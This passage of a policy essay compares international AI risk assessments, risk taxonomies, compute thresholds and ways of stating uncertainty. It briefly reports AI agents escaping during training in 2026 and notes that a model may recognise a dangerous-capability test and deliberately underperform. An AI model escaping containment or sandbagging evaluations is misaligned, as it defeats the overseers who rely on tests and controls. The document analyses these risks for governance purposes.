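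The yearly report would need a permanent home, and they found no ideal host. The OECD has long experience of producing expert reports, but its members are mostly wealthy and Western-aligned, and China would be unlikely to join as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, seemed more independent and inclusive, but it often depends on funding for single projects. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical talent but few members. They advised against giving both reports to the UN, because the slower, more political report might compromise the other's speed and independence.

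They also worried about how the two would fit together. The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input, and each body could invite the other to its meetings or share advisers. But neither should have to wait for the other before publishing, and nobody should press the scientists to make their findings agree with the UN's.

Claire Dennis and Kwan Yee Ng, who helped make the proposal, also contributed to the 2025 Safety Report, one of the projects it concerned. They were therefore not outsiders when they argued for keeping a report of that kind, though their argument may still be right.

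What governments and scientists went on to build looks like the proposal from a distance and differs from it in important ways.

| Feature | Proposal, August 2024 | Arrangement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the UN report | Wide range of risks and benefits | The same, without military uses |
| Authors of the UN report | Scientists together with governments | 40 independent experts |
| Timing of the UN report | A cycle of several years | Annual, with briefs in between |
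| Scope of the other report | Risks of advanced AI | The same since 2026; broader in 2025 |
| Home of the other report | A permanent international host | A secretariat in Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec |
| Links between the two | Formal agreement, shared advisers, observers | One chair in common and several shared experts |

The biggest difference is in who writes the UN report. Pouget and colleagues had considered a scientist-led UN process modelled on the UN's committee on atomic radiation. Governments comment on that committee's reports but do not approve them. They expected this model to work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has scientists from only 31 countries and avoids economic questions. They feared that a purely scientific process at the UN would dilute the content on AI's risks and miss the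 political benefits of involving governments.

The evidence so far is against the fear of dilution, since the Panel's first brief dealt entirely with loss of control. The fear about political benefits will be harder to judge until governments have to act on one of the Panel's findings.

The Panel's speed also weakens one of the main arguments for a second body. Pouget and colleagues expected the broad report to be slow largely because officials would help to write it. The UN left officials out of the drafting, so its broad assessment appears about as often as the narrow one. The argument from depth remains, and the two reports do complement each other there. The Panel cited the 2026 Safety Report several times, for instance on what makes an AI system misaligned, and so did not have to develop that material itself.

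Two bodies could also provide a second opinion. If separate groups of experts look at the same evidence on deceptive AI and reach the same conclusion, governments have more reason to believe it. But the present groups overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both Panel members, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Shared members help each body know what the other is doing, as the 2024 proposal intended, but they also make it more likely that both will overlook the same things.

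The Safety Report's legitimacy is narrower than the Panel's, because about 30 countries nominate its advisers and one government provides much of its staff. In February 2025, ministers narrowed the remit of the British institute that helps run the report's secretariat. Nothing indicates that this influenced the report's change of scope, and its independent writers have full discretion over the content. But the report would be more secure if it did not depend on one government's priorities, which is why Pouget and colleagues wanted a permanent host. They also thought that if the world could sustain only one process, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most practical.

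### A core with supplements, and the ozone panels

Governments have before now divided an assessment without splitting it between rival organisations. Three panels advise them under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer and the chemicals in the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how extra ultraviolet radiation affects people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, many of whose experts work in industry, studies substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals and their costs.

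All three panels report at least every four years to the same governments, and their chairs combine the main findings in a joint synthesis. The technology panel also reports every year, and governments can ask any of the panels for extra work. In 2018, for example, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical once common in insulating foam, were rising again. Governments asked the scientific panel to examine the emissions and the technology panel to examine their possible sources. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

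The ozone panels divide their work by type of question rather than by severity of harm. An AI assessment could do the same, with one panel on what AI systems can do, another on their effects on people and societies, and a third on which safeguards work. All three panels would assess both deepfakes and engineered pathogens. A specialist in testing models would not have to choose between a body for present harms and one for catastrophes.

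The plan fits AI imperfectly. A panel on effects would have plenty of evidence about fraud but almost none about a catastrophe that has not happened, so it might say little about the worst risks unless its mandate required it to. The ozone panels also cover a small family of chemicals and can wait four years between assessments. They serve a treaty with binding limits, which gives governments a reason to read their reports.

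A core with supplements would copy only the common membership and the joint synthesis. The core report would come out every year and cover what AI systems can do, how reliable the tests are, the severe risks named in the mandate, and the most serious documented harms. Specialist teams would write supplements on subjects such as the environment, copyright or child safety, each on its own schedule. A brief like the one on AI agents would be an unplanned supplement.

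A core assessment with supplements does well on speed because a late supplement would not delay the core. It also lets the body recruit experts on copyright law for one supplement without keeping them for ten years. And it keeps the common membership that legitimacy largely depends on.

The main danger of a core with supplements is that people will treat the supplements as unimportant. Officials would read the core first and perhaps nothing else, so governments would fight over its contents, much as they now fight over scope. If money ran short, the supplements would be the easiest to cut. Drafters can reduce this danger by giving the supplements their own budget and requiring the core to report the main findings of each one. They can also let the experts move a subject into the core when the evidence changes.

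For a new body, a core report with supplements looks like the best of the three designs. The Scientific Panel is already close to it, with an annual report and thematic briefs, though it has no separate teams for long supplements. Merging the Safety Report into the Panel would probably be a mistake, because the Panel relies on the report's depth and would lose even the limited second opinion the report provides. An easier improvement would be for the two bodies to publish a joint list of the topics each covers.

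### What falls between two assessments

Such a list would have to start with military AI, which the Panel may not cover. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report also left out lethal autonomous weapons, on the ground that such topics are "covered in other fora".

Governments do discuss military AI in other forums. They have long discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under a 1981 convention on conventional weapons, and Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that those discussions expanded to New York in 2025. The UN Secretary-General published a first report on military AI that year, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. But negotiations between diplomats don't replace regular assessment of the evidence by scientists. The Panel calls itself the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment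 of AI, so as long as it must avoid military uses, no standing UN body assesses them scientifically.

According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the diplomatic discussions also had a narrow scope for a decade, focusing mostly on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2023 they have widened to AI that helps with targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, partly because of its reported use in Gaza and Ukraine. An assessment of AI's risks should probably cover even cases where a person makes the final decision, such as when a tired officer takes seconds to approve a list of targets that software proposed.

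Experts also can't easily separate military from civilian AI. SIPRI (2025) found that people can misuse civilian AI for cyberattacks, influence operations and weapons development, and that the open release of very capable models could affect how countries compete in military technology. The Panel may assess whether AI helps a terrorist group make a pathogen, but it treats the misuse of biological technology as outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain. The model, the missing safeguard and the victims could be the same in both cases. After an outbreak or cyberattack of unknown origin, the Panel might not know whether it is allowed to investigate until someone identifies the attacker.

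Narrow AI could also be neglected, although some of its harms, such as biased facial recognition, are already documented. The Safety Report excludes it, and Pouget and colleagues criticised the original plan for leaving out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people. The Panel may cover such systems but has made general-purpose AI its main topic.

The hardest gaps to notice are missed connections between subjects, such as the effect of misinformation on the response to a pandemic. The ozone treaty ran into a similar difficulty when companies replaced some of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2005 the climate panel and the ozone treaty's technology panel wrote a joint report on these and other substitutes, but governments did not agree to phase hydrofluorocarbons down under the ozone treaty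 until 2016.

Drafters could call for a joint chapter of that kind every year from the Safety Report and the Scientific Panel. They could also require each body to list what it has excluded and name the organisation that covers it, or say that none does. If governments insist on keeping military AI out, the text could exclude only what armed forces do with AI. Experts could then still assess the properties that would make a civilian model dangerous no matter who used it.

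## Classifying risks so that different countries can use one list

The Safety Report and the Scientific Panel classify AI risks differently, so even a joint list of the topics each covers would require some translation between their categories. National frameworks use still other categories. A body that wants many countries to use its list needs categories that officials in each country can match to their own.

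The categories in a list affect which risks people compare. If a list has one entry for fraud and another for threats to national security, readers will compare a hijacked bank account with other frauds and a hijacked power station with missile attacks, even if the attackers used the same AI model for both. Categories also affect which ministry is responsible for a risk. Most governments would assign the fraud to the police or a bank regulator and the power station attack to a defence ministry or cybersecurity agency, and the officials handling the two cases might never discuss the model with each other.

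Merging the existing lists would not solve this. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 classifications of AI risk, nearly all published after 2020, and extracted 1,725 entries from them. The average classification covered only 8 of the 24 kinds of risk the paper identified. The classifications also used the same name for different risks. "Privacy" could refer to a model repeating personal details from its training data, which a company can fix by changing the model, or to government surveillance of citizens, which only the government can stop.

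### An AI that finds software flaws

Most software contains mistakes that could let an intruder in, and AI has become good at finding them. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. Software companies can use this ability to repair their products. But suppose a gang uses such a model to break into online shops and spend money from customers' cards, and another group uses the same model to attack the software that controls power stations and shuts down dozens at once.

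A drafter who sorts risks by date will put thefts committed by using AI to attack software under near-term harms, and a blackout caused the same way under long-term risks. Two teams will then test the same model for the same skill. If the company restricts who can use the model to attack software, both risks will fall, but each team will see only part of the benefit. The drafter will also have to move blackouts to the near-term list after the first one happens.

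People who sort risks by date may disagree about the dates. Daniela Rus, a computer scientist at MIT, classed cyberattacks, privacy breaches and misinformation as short-term risks, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The blackout would be a short-term risk on that list.

Sorting by cause keeps the thefts and the blackout together. Bengio and colleagues used three groups:

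- Malicious use, where people set out to do harm: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions, where the AI itself goes wrong: unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks, which come from widespread use of highly capable AI: effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

Both attacks are malicious use, so the same experts can examine how quickly the skill is improving and whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

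The arrangement works less well if nobody ordered the attack, as when OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, because the same skill would then belong under malfunctions. Separating the two makes sense because a company keeps criminals out by controlling access to a model, but restrains an agent through training and containment. But investigators may need months to learn whether a person was behind an attack. The word "malfunction" also implies a technical fault, and Tucker and colleagues, who held OpenAI responsible for the 2026 incident, would presumably object to that. A neutral heading, such as "AI acts without a person directing it", would describe what happened.

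### Sorting by who is vulnerable

An advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General preferred to start with the people and institutions that AI could harm. In the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its members called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change so quickly. They sorted risks into four groups:

- Individuals, including their dignity, health, rights and opportunities.
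- Politics and society, including security, elections, trust and the treatment of minorities.
- The economy, including concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology and the stability of infrastructure.
- The environment, including energy, water and minerals.

They wanted governments to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable. This approach suits ministries that serve a particular group. For children, the advisory body grouped together privacy, addictive design, access to AI in their own languages and long-term effects on development, which a technical classification would put in separate categories.

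The body polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries and found that their concerns varied by region and gender, so a list might miss some people's worries. When it asked which groups the experts particularly feared for, 46 of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer mentioned the global South and 43 mentioned marginalised communities.

This classification splits the software-flaw example across three categories. Organised crime belongs under politics and society, critical infrastructure under the economy, and a patient whose ventilator stops during the blackout under individuals. The split is useful for deciding whom to warn or compensate, but much less useful for deciding how to test the model, because the same model is involved in every case.

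### Sorting by severity and reversibility

A list could instead begin with how bad a harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. Companies can voluntarily use Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists features that help to identify a systemic risk. These include harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, harm that happens quickly, the ability to set off further risks, and the power of a few people to cause disproportionate damage.

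The code also grades incidents. Companies that sign it have to send regulators a first report within a number of days that depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the company's model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

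A company has to report a wrecked power grid sooner than a death. Officials who hear about the grid early may be able to prevent deaths. The card thefts could fall under the 15-day deadline for harm to property, or the five-day deadline if the breach was serious enough.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a government-backed guide from September 2025, has five grades that run from low to extremely serious risk. Regulators would assign them according to where a system operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese technical standards.)

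Severity describes an event better than it describes a kind of risk. The same ability to find software flaws can cost a shop a few hundred dollars or leave a country without electricity. If the list were grouped by severity, new evidence about scale could move an entry to a different group. Severity works better as a grade attached to each entry, which experts can revise without reorganizing the list.

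### Causal factors and domains in the MIT repository

Slattery and colleagues built two classifications because they concluded that one was not enough. The first uses three fields to record how a risk comes about. "Entity" records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, and "intent" records whether the outcome was expected. "Timing" records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, which is when a developer puts a system into use. Each field also has an "other" option.

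The timing field records whether a risk arises before or after an AI system is deployed, which is easy to confuse with whether the risk is near or distant. OpenAI's agents were still in training and evaluation when they escaped, so that incident counts as "pre-deployment", although it has already happened. A takeover by an AI system released in thirty years would count as "post-deployment". In the repository, 62% of entries concern risks after deployment and 13% concern risks before it, but these figures don't measure how soon people expect the harm.

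The other classification sorts risks into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains divide into 24 subdomains. An entry can belong to more than one, whereas each causal field allows only one answer.

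The two classifications handle the software-flaw example better together than either would alone. The thefts and the blackout have the same causal fields, since both are human, intentional and after deployment. The domains separate fraud from cyberattacks and mass harm, though both remain under misuse.

| Way of sorting | Card thefts | Nationwide blackout | Kept together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Near-term | Long-term | No |
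| Cause (Safety Report) | Malicious use | Malicious use | Yes |
| Who is vulnerable (UN advisory body) | Politics and society, as organised crime | Economy, as critical infrastructure | No |
| Severity (EU incident deadlines) | 5 or 15 days | 2 days | No |
| Causal factors (MIT) | Human, intentional, after deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment | Yes |
| Domain (MIT) | Misuse: fraud | Misuse: cyberattacks and mass harm | In the domain but not the subdomain |

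Slattery and colleagues have not formally checked whether people outside their team would put the same risk in the same category of the MIT scheme, which is the test that matters most for an international body. A drafter could run that test cheaply by asking officials from ten countries to classify the same fifty incidents and comparing their answers. The repository also leaves out likelihood and severity. Its searches covered only documents in English, so it probably under-represents Chinese, Arabic and Latin American thinking about risk.

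### How national and regional frameworks divide the ground

Governments have already written categories into laws and guidance, and they will read any international list with those in mind.

The EU's AI Act has two separate schemes for classifying risks. One sorts AI systems by intended use. It bans some practices and treats other uses as "high-risk", including hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The other applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which regulators identify mainly by their capabilities (provision quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). The code of practice specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When companies look for systemic risks in their own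 models, they also have to consider other risks, including discrimination, privacy and damage to the environment.

The blackout belongs under the code's cyberattack heading, which mentions automated discovery of software flaws, rather than under "critical infrastructure" in the high-risk list. That entry concerns AI that helps run a power grid safely, not AI used to attack one.

China's Framework 2.0 is not binding, although officials may turn parts of it into technical standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that it covers nearly thirty risks. The framework sorts them into inherent risks, which come from flaws in models and data, application risks, which come from how people use them, and derivative risks, which are wider effects on society and the environment. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration,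 Risk Management* (2025) lists bias, leaked personal data, misuse of critical infrastructure, disinformation and crime among the risks. The 2024 version put cyberattacks under "cyberspace" risks and crime under "real-world" risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), so it would have split the software-flaw example between two categories.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that China's binding rules instead classify AI services mainly by their capacity to shape political discourse, and services that can influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment. Chinese and European delegates could therefore both accept an entry called "manipulation", but Europeans might use it to protect political debate and Chinese officials to control it.

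South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, regulates both uses of AI and AI models. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, drinking water, health care, hiring and lending, and requires labels on realistic AI-generated content. Developers of the largest models have to assess and reduce risks, but the Act does not list which risks.

The G7 countries' voluntary code for developers, agreed in 2023 through their Hiroshima process, lists weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, threats to health and safety, models that copy themselves, bias, privacy violations and disinformation. It puts the discovery of software flaws under cyber capabilities but interference with critical infrastructure under health and safety, which divides the example in yet another way.

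The table shows which risks each framework names or regulates through a particular use.

| Risk | EU Act and code | China, Framework 2.0 | South Korea's Act | G7 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In all four** | | | | |
| Biased or unfair decisions about people | Yes | Yes | Yes, through uses such as hiring | Yes |
| Harm involving critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes, through uses such as energy | Yes |
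| Deceptive AI-generated content | Yes | Yes | Yes, through labelling | Yes |
| **In some** | | | | |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| AI that escapes human control | Yes | Yes | Not named | In part: models that copy themselves |
| Environmental damage | Yes, as an example | Yes | Not named | Not named |
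| **In one** | | | | |
| Job losses | Not named | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Non-human welfare | Yes, as an example | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| **Training threshold (FLOP)** | 10²⁵ | About 10²⁶ | About 10²⁶ | None |

All four frameworks cover bias, infrastructure and deceptive content, which supporters of a broad assessment want to include. Weapons and cyberattacks are missing only from the South Korean column, and a Korean developer could still have to test for them under its general duty to assess risks.

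By contrast, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies four dangers on which the major powers are converging: attacks on infrastructure and nuclear command systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. These nearly match the four risks in the EU code. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also finds that the code serves many of the same goals as Chinese plans for AI emergencies.

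Countries do seem to agree on severe risks, but they also share other concerns. The GCSP commentary promotes a proposed compact limited to those four dangers, which may explain why it barely discusses shared concern over bias or infrastructure failures. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) lists the twelve risk categories in the US government's guidance for generative AI. They include both harmful bias and weapons information, but none is specifically about AI that escapes human control.

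Frameworks that share a concern may still categorize risks differently. The Eticas taxonomy, designed for AI auditors, has only four categories with clear equivalents in the Chinese framework. An international list would therefore need a table showing which categories correspond, with blanks where no equivalent exists.

### Thresholds for the largest models

Even with an agreed list of risks, governments need a way to decide which models to examine for the severe ones. Several governments use the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. Models trained with more computation are usually more capable, and regulators can measure that computation before they know what a model can do.

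The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. According to GCSP, South Korea combines a reference point of about 10²⁶ FLOP with tests of capability and social impact, and the Chinese framework's tier for advanced systems is near the same number. The Chinese figure is less certain, because Sheehan and Singer describe a grading system based on intelligence, use and scale, and do not mention computation.

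The Korean and Chinese thresholds are roughly the same, while the European one is a tenth as high. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be at five times the European threshold but only half the Korean one.

The thresholds proposed for international agreements vary far more. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found suggestions from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. They also reported a dispute over whether to count only the computation used for a model's initial training or to include what it uses for later improvements and for answering questions. Two countries could therefore adopt the same threshold and still disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

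Any fixed computation threshold will also become outdated, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. GCSP reports a proposal for an international reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be reviewed regularly and would also require that a model's capabilities go well beyond those of earlier models. That makes sense as a first filter, but a smaller model trained specifically to find software flaws could fall below the band and still be dangerous. An assessment's entry on cyberattacks should therefore include models below the threshold.

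### Double counting, catch-all categories and words with two meanings

Some overlap between categories is harmless unless someone counts the entries. The UN advisory body listed both autonomous weapons and discrimination under risks to individuals and again under risks to society. This helps readers find these risks sooner, but a government that split its budget equally among the entries would fund both risks twice.

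Overlap can also distort expert surveys. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts put both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks" among the five risks with the most severe expected harm. Finding software flaws is a dangerous capability, and the blackout is a cyberattack that uses it, so an expert worried about that one blackout could have raised both scores. A list can avoid this by giving each risk one main entry and cross-referencing it elsewhere.

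Catch-all categories cause the opposite problem by grouping unlike things. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Risks from Advanced AI and How to Govern Them* sorts risks by type of harm: physical, property, psychological, societal, geopolitical and technological. The technological category includes "risks from autonomous systems", which is a source of harm rather than a type. A death caused by a runaway system could therefore go there or under physical harm.

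China's "derivative risks" category is a catch-all with greater consequences. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article (Jiang, 2025), includes in it lost jobs, strained supplies of electricity and water, emotional dependence on chatbots, and a future AI that competes with humanity for control. A labour ministry could reasonably take responsibility for lost jobs, but no ministry could take responsibility for all of these risks. Some leftovers are unavoidable. Slattery and colleagues filed 21% of the risks they coded under "other" because the cause was ambiguous or involved both people and AI, but that label at least makes clear that the risks are leftovers. If the leftover category keeps growing, the experts will know that they need new headings.

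The most dangerous confusion for a treaty comes from the term "systemic risk", which has different technical and legal meanings. Bengio and colleagues count mass unemployment as a systemic risk but not an AI-designed pathogen, because someone has to misuse AI to make the pathogen. The EU code lists the pathogen as a specified systemic risk and leaves out unemployment. Bengio and colleagues point out the difference in a footnote, which delegates may never read.

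Scholefield and colleagues excluded "systemic risks", meaning effects on jobs, the environment and inequality, from their proposals for an AI safety treaty. In the EU, the term includes risks from weapons and loss of control. If drafters copied the exclusion into a treaty, a European lawyer could therefore read it as removing the risks the treaty was meant to address.

"Loss of control" also means different things in different documents. The EU code uses it to mean that people can no longer direct, change or shut down a model. China's framework also uses the phrase "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that extremists could obtain dangerous know-how. Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A shared list needs a one-sentence description of each risk that makes sense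 without its label, and translators should check the description before anyone debates the label.

### One entry for the software flaw

Cause is the best main heading for a shared list because it keeps together risks that call for the same tests and safeguards. The other ways of sorting can supply details within each entry. For the AI that finds software flaws, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
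|---|---|
| Description | People use AI to find and exploit flaws in software |
| Cause | Human, intentional |
| Related entry | AI exploits software flaws without a person directing it |
| Who could suffer | Cardholders, shops, hospitals, anyone who depends on the power grid |
| Severity and reversibility | From small, refundable thefts to widespread damage that may be irreversible |
| Evidence | Separate ratings for theft and for large-scale disruption |
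| Nearest national categories | EU: cyber offence; G7: offensive cyber capabilities; China: cyberattacks and crime |
| Who answers | Each government fills this in |

Governments organise their ministries differently, so they would leave the last field blank in the international text. One country could give the thefts to its bank regulator and the power grid to its energy ministry, and both agencies would work from the same evidence about the model.

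## Weighing documented harms against uncertain catastrophes

The entry for software flaws covers both stolen card payments and a nationwide blackout, but officials still have to decide how much attention each deserves. Researchers can estimate the number of thefts and interview the victims. The blackout has not happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

### The evidence dilemma

Both existing assessments call this kind of problem the evidence dilemma. AI changes within months, while evidence about its effects can take years to collect. Bengio and colleagues warn that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In its July report for the United Nations, the Scientific Panel stressed the danger of waiting, because the evidence may come too late to use. The Panel still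 considered the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Harder tests, research into how models work inside, and monitoring after release can all produce evidence sooner.

The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media robust, so a government gains little by waiting for more proof that sexual deepfakes hurt people. The evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, so early action against them is more likely to be misdirected.

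It also matters whether a government can correct a mistake. A rule that makes companies report incidents is easy to repeal, and it produces evidence in the meantime. But nobody can recall a powerful model once a company has published its weights. Delaying publication lets the company still choose to publish or withhold the weights, but people who could have used the model go without it during the delay.

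### What each kind of evidence can support

Incident records can establish that a harm happens, and often how it happens, but they are poor at showing how common it is. The OECD's incident monitor has recorded a steep rise since 2021 in events involving AI-generated content, but some of that rise may reflect more reporting. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often hide AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Public surveys are better for measuring how common a harm is. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Even that figure leaves out victims who don't know the images exist.

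Laboratory tests show what an AI system can do under particular conditions, and they can mislead in either direction. A model may score too high because it memorised the answers, or too low because it recognised a dangerous-capability test and underperformed. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, whereas a successful demonstration is strong evidence of an ability. In 2026 a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine. Engineers can check such a flaw directly, but they cannot infer from it how many attackers will use such a model or whether defenders will repair the flaws first.

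Laboratory results are an especially uncertain guide to societal harms that depend on how people behave. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people shifted their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, and by 9 points after talking to another person. This is good evidence that AI can persuade people, but much weaker evidence about its effect on elections, where voters hear many competing messages and may care more about the answer.

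Expert surveys are useful when there is little other evidence, and they can show a drafter where specialists agree and whose views an assessment has left out. But they measure opinion, however many experts take part. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that AI research, unlike climate science, has no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting. Experts' estimates of when AI will reach a given level of performance can differ by decades or even centuries.

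A forecast about a defined event can be checked later. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with strong records, gave 8%. Forecasters put the chance at 18% assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Assessors can use a conditional forecast like this to tell governments which milestone to watch for.

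Forecasts of AI's effects vary even more than forecasts of its abilities. The Scientific Panel reported one estimate that AI would add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The Panel also cited a large forecasting exercise in which most of the disagreement was about outcomes within a given scenario of AI progress, so experts who agree about how capable AI will become may still disagree about what it will do to wages.

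### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

Scenarios describe possible futures but not how probable they are. The OECD developed four scenarios for AI in 2030, which Bengio and colleagues included in the Safety Report.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | How it might come about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs a lot of help | Training methods reach their limits, or investment drops | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
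| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant on a computer, but cannot reliably learn new skills | Larger models still improve, by less each time | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks that take people a month, under general direction | Computing power and data keep growing, and algorithms improve | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
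| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals by itself | AI contributes more and more to AI research | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

A panel can test its list by asking how serious each risk would be in each of the four scenarios. Voice-cloning fraud would be serious even if progress stalled, because the existing tools would still work. Loss of control depends much more on continued or accelerating progress, and job losses could vary greatly between scenarios. A government that doubts the forecasts of rapid progress would then know which risks still matter if it is right.

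The four scenarios in the table should not be treated as equally likely. Bengio and colleagues called all of them plausible on evidence published before December 2025, but the scenario in which progress stalls soon after 2025 already looks wrong. The Scientific Panel reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Experts should revise the scenarios when results like this arrive, or governments will keep planning for a future that has become unlikely.

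### Confidence and likelihood

A panel weighing so many kinds of evidence needs a standard way to tell readers how much it knows. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-known vocabulary for this. Its experts try to reach agreement through discussion rather than by voting. Where they cannot agree, they use standard terms for their uncertainty and may describe competing interpretations. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, borrow from the IPCC's methods.

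The IPCC's guidance to its authors separates two questions. One is how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is a judgement about the state of knowledge and is not expressed as a percentage.

The other question is how probable an outcome is. Authors answer it only when they have grounds for a numerical estimate, and normally only when their confidence is high. The main terms are:

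| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A finding about AI with a confidence rating might read: "Criminals use AI-generated voices and images to commit fraud (robust evidence, high agreement; very high confidence)." This finding does not cover how common the fraud is, and the evidence on that is poor.

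A finding about likelihood might read, "In a listening test, a person who hears an AI clone of a voice is likely to mistake it for the real speaker (66–100%; medium confidence)." Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners made that mistake 80% of the time. One study is weak evidence for a probability, so the finding also needs the confidence rating.

Catastrophic risks fit this vocabulary less well. An author might assign limited evidence, low agreement and low confidence to the claim that today's safeguards would keep much more capable agents under control. A hurried minister could read "low confidence" as "probably false", when it means that experts don't know. Another problem is that "exceptionally unlikely", the lowest term on the likelihood scale, covers both one chance in a hundred and one in a million. That difference matters a great deal for a disaster that would kill millions,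 so authors should give a numerical range as well as the term.

Even so, calibrated terms would improve on much of what officials hear. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a fair warning for a press release, but nobody could use it to compare risks, because it is true whether the chance of harm is 50% or one in a billion.

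The terms can also show where a consensus is weak. The Scientific Panel described its July report as a broad consensus that no member had to endorse in every detail. Readers cannot tell from that description which details a member would reject, but a rating of agreement beside each finding could show this.

### Unlikely outcomes with very high damage

Climate scientists have had to report on unlikely disasters too. In 2021 the IPCC projected that, with very high emissions, the sea would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists do not understand ice sheets well enough. Someone designing a seaside car park might plan for the likely range, while someone designing a nuclear power station there would want to know about the 2 metres. The IPCC served both by reporting the higher figure separately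 and explaining why it was uncertain.

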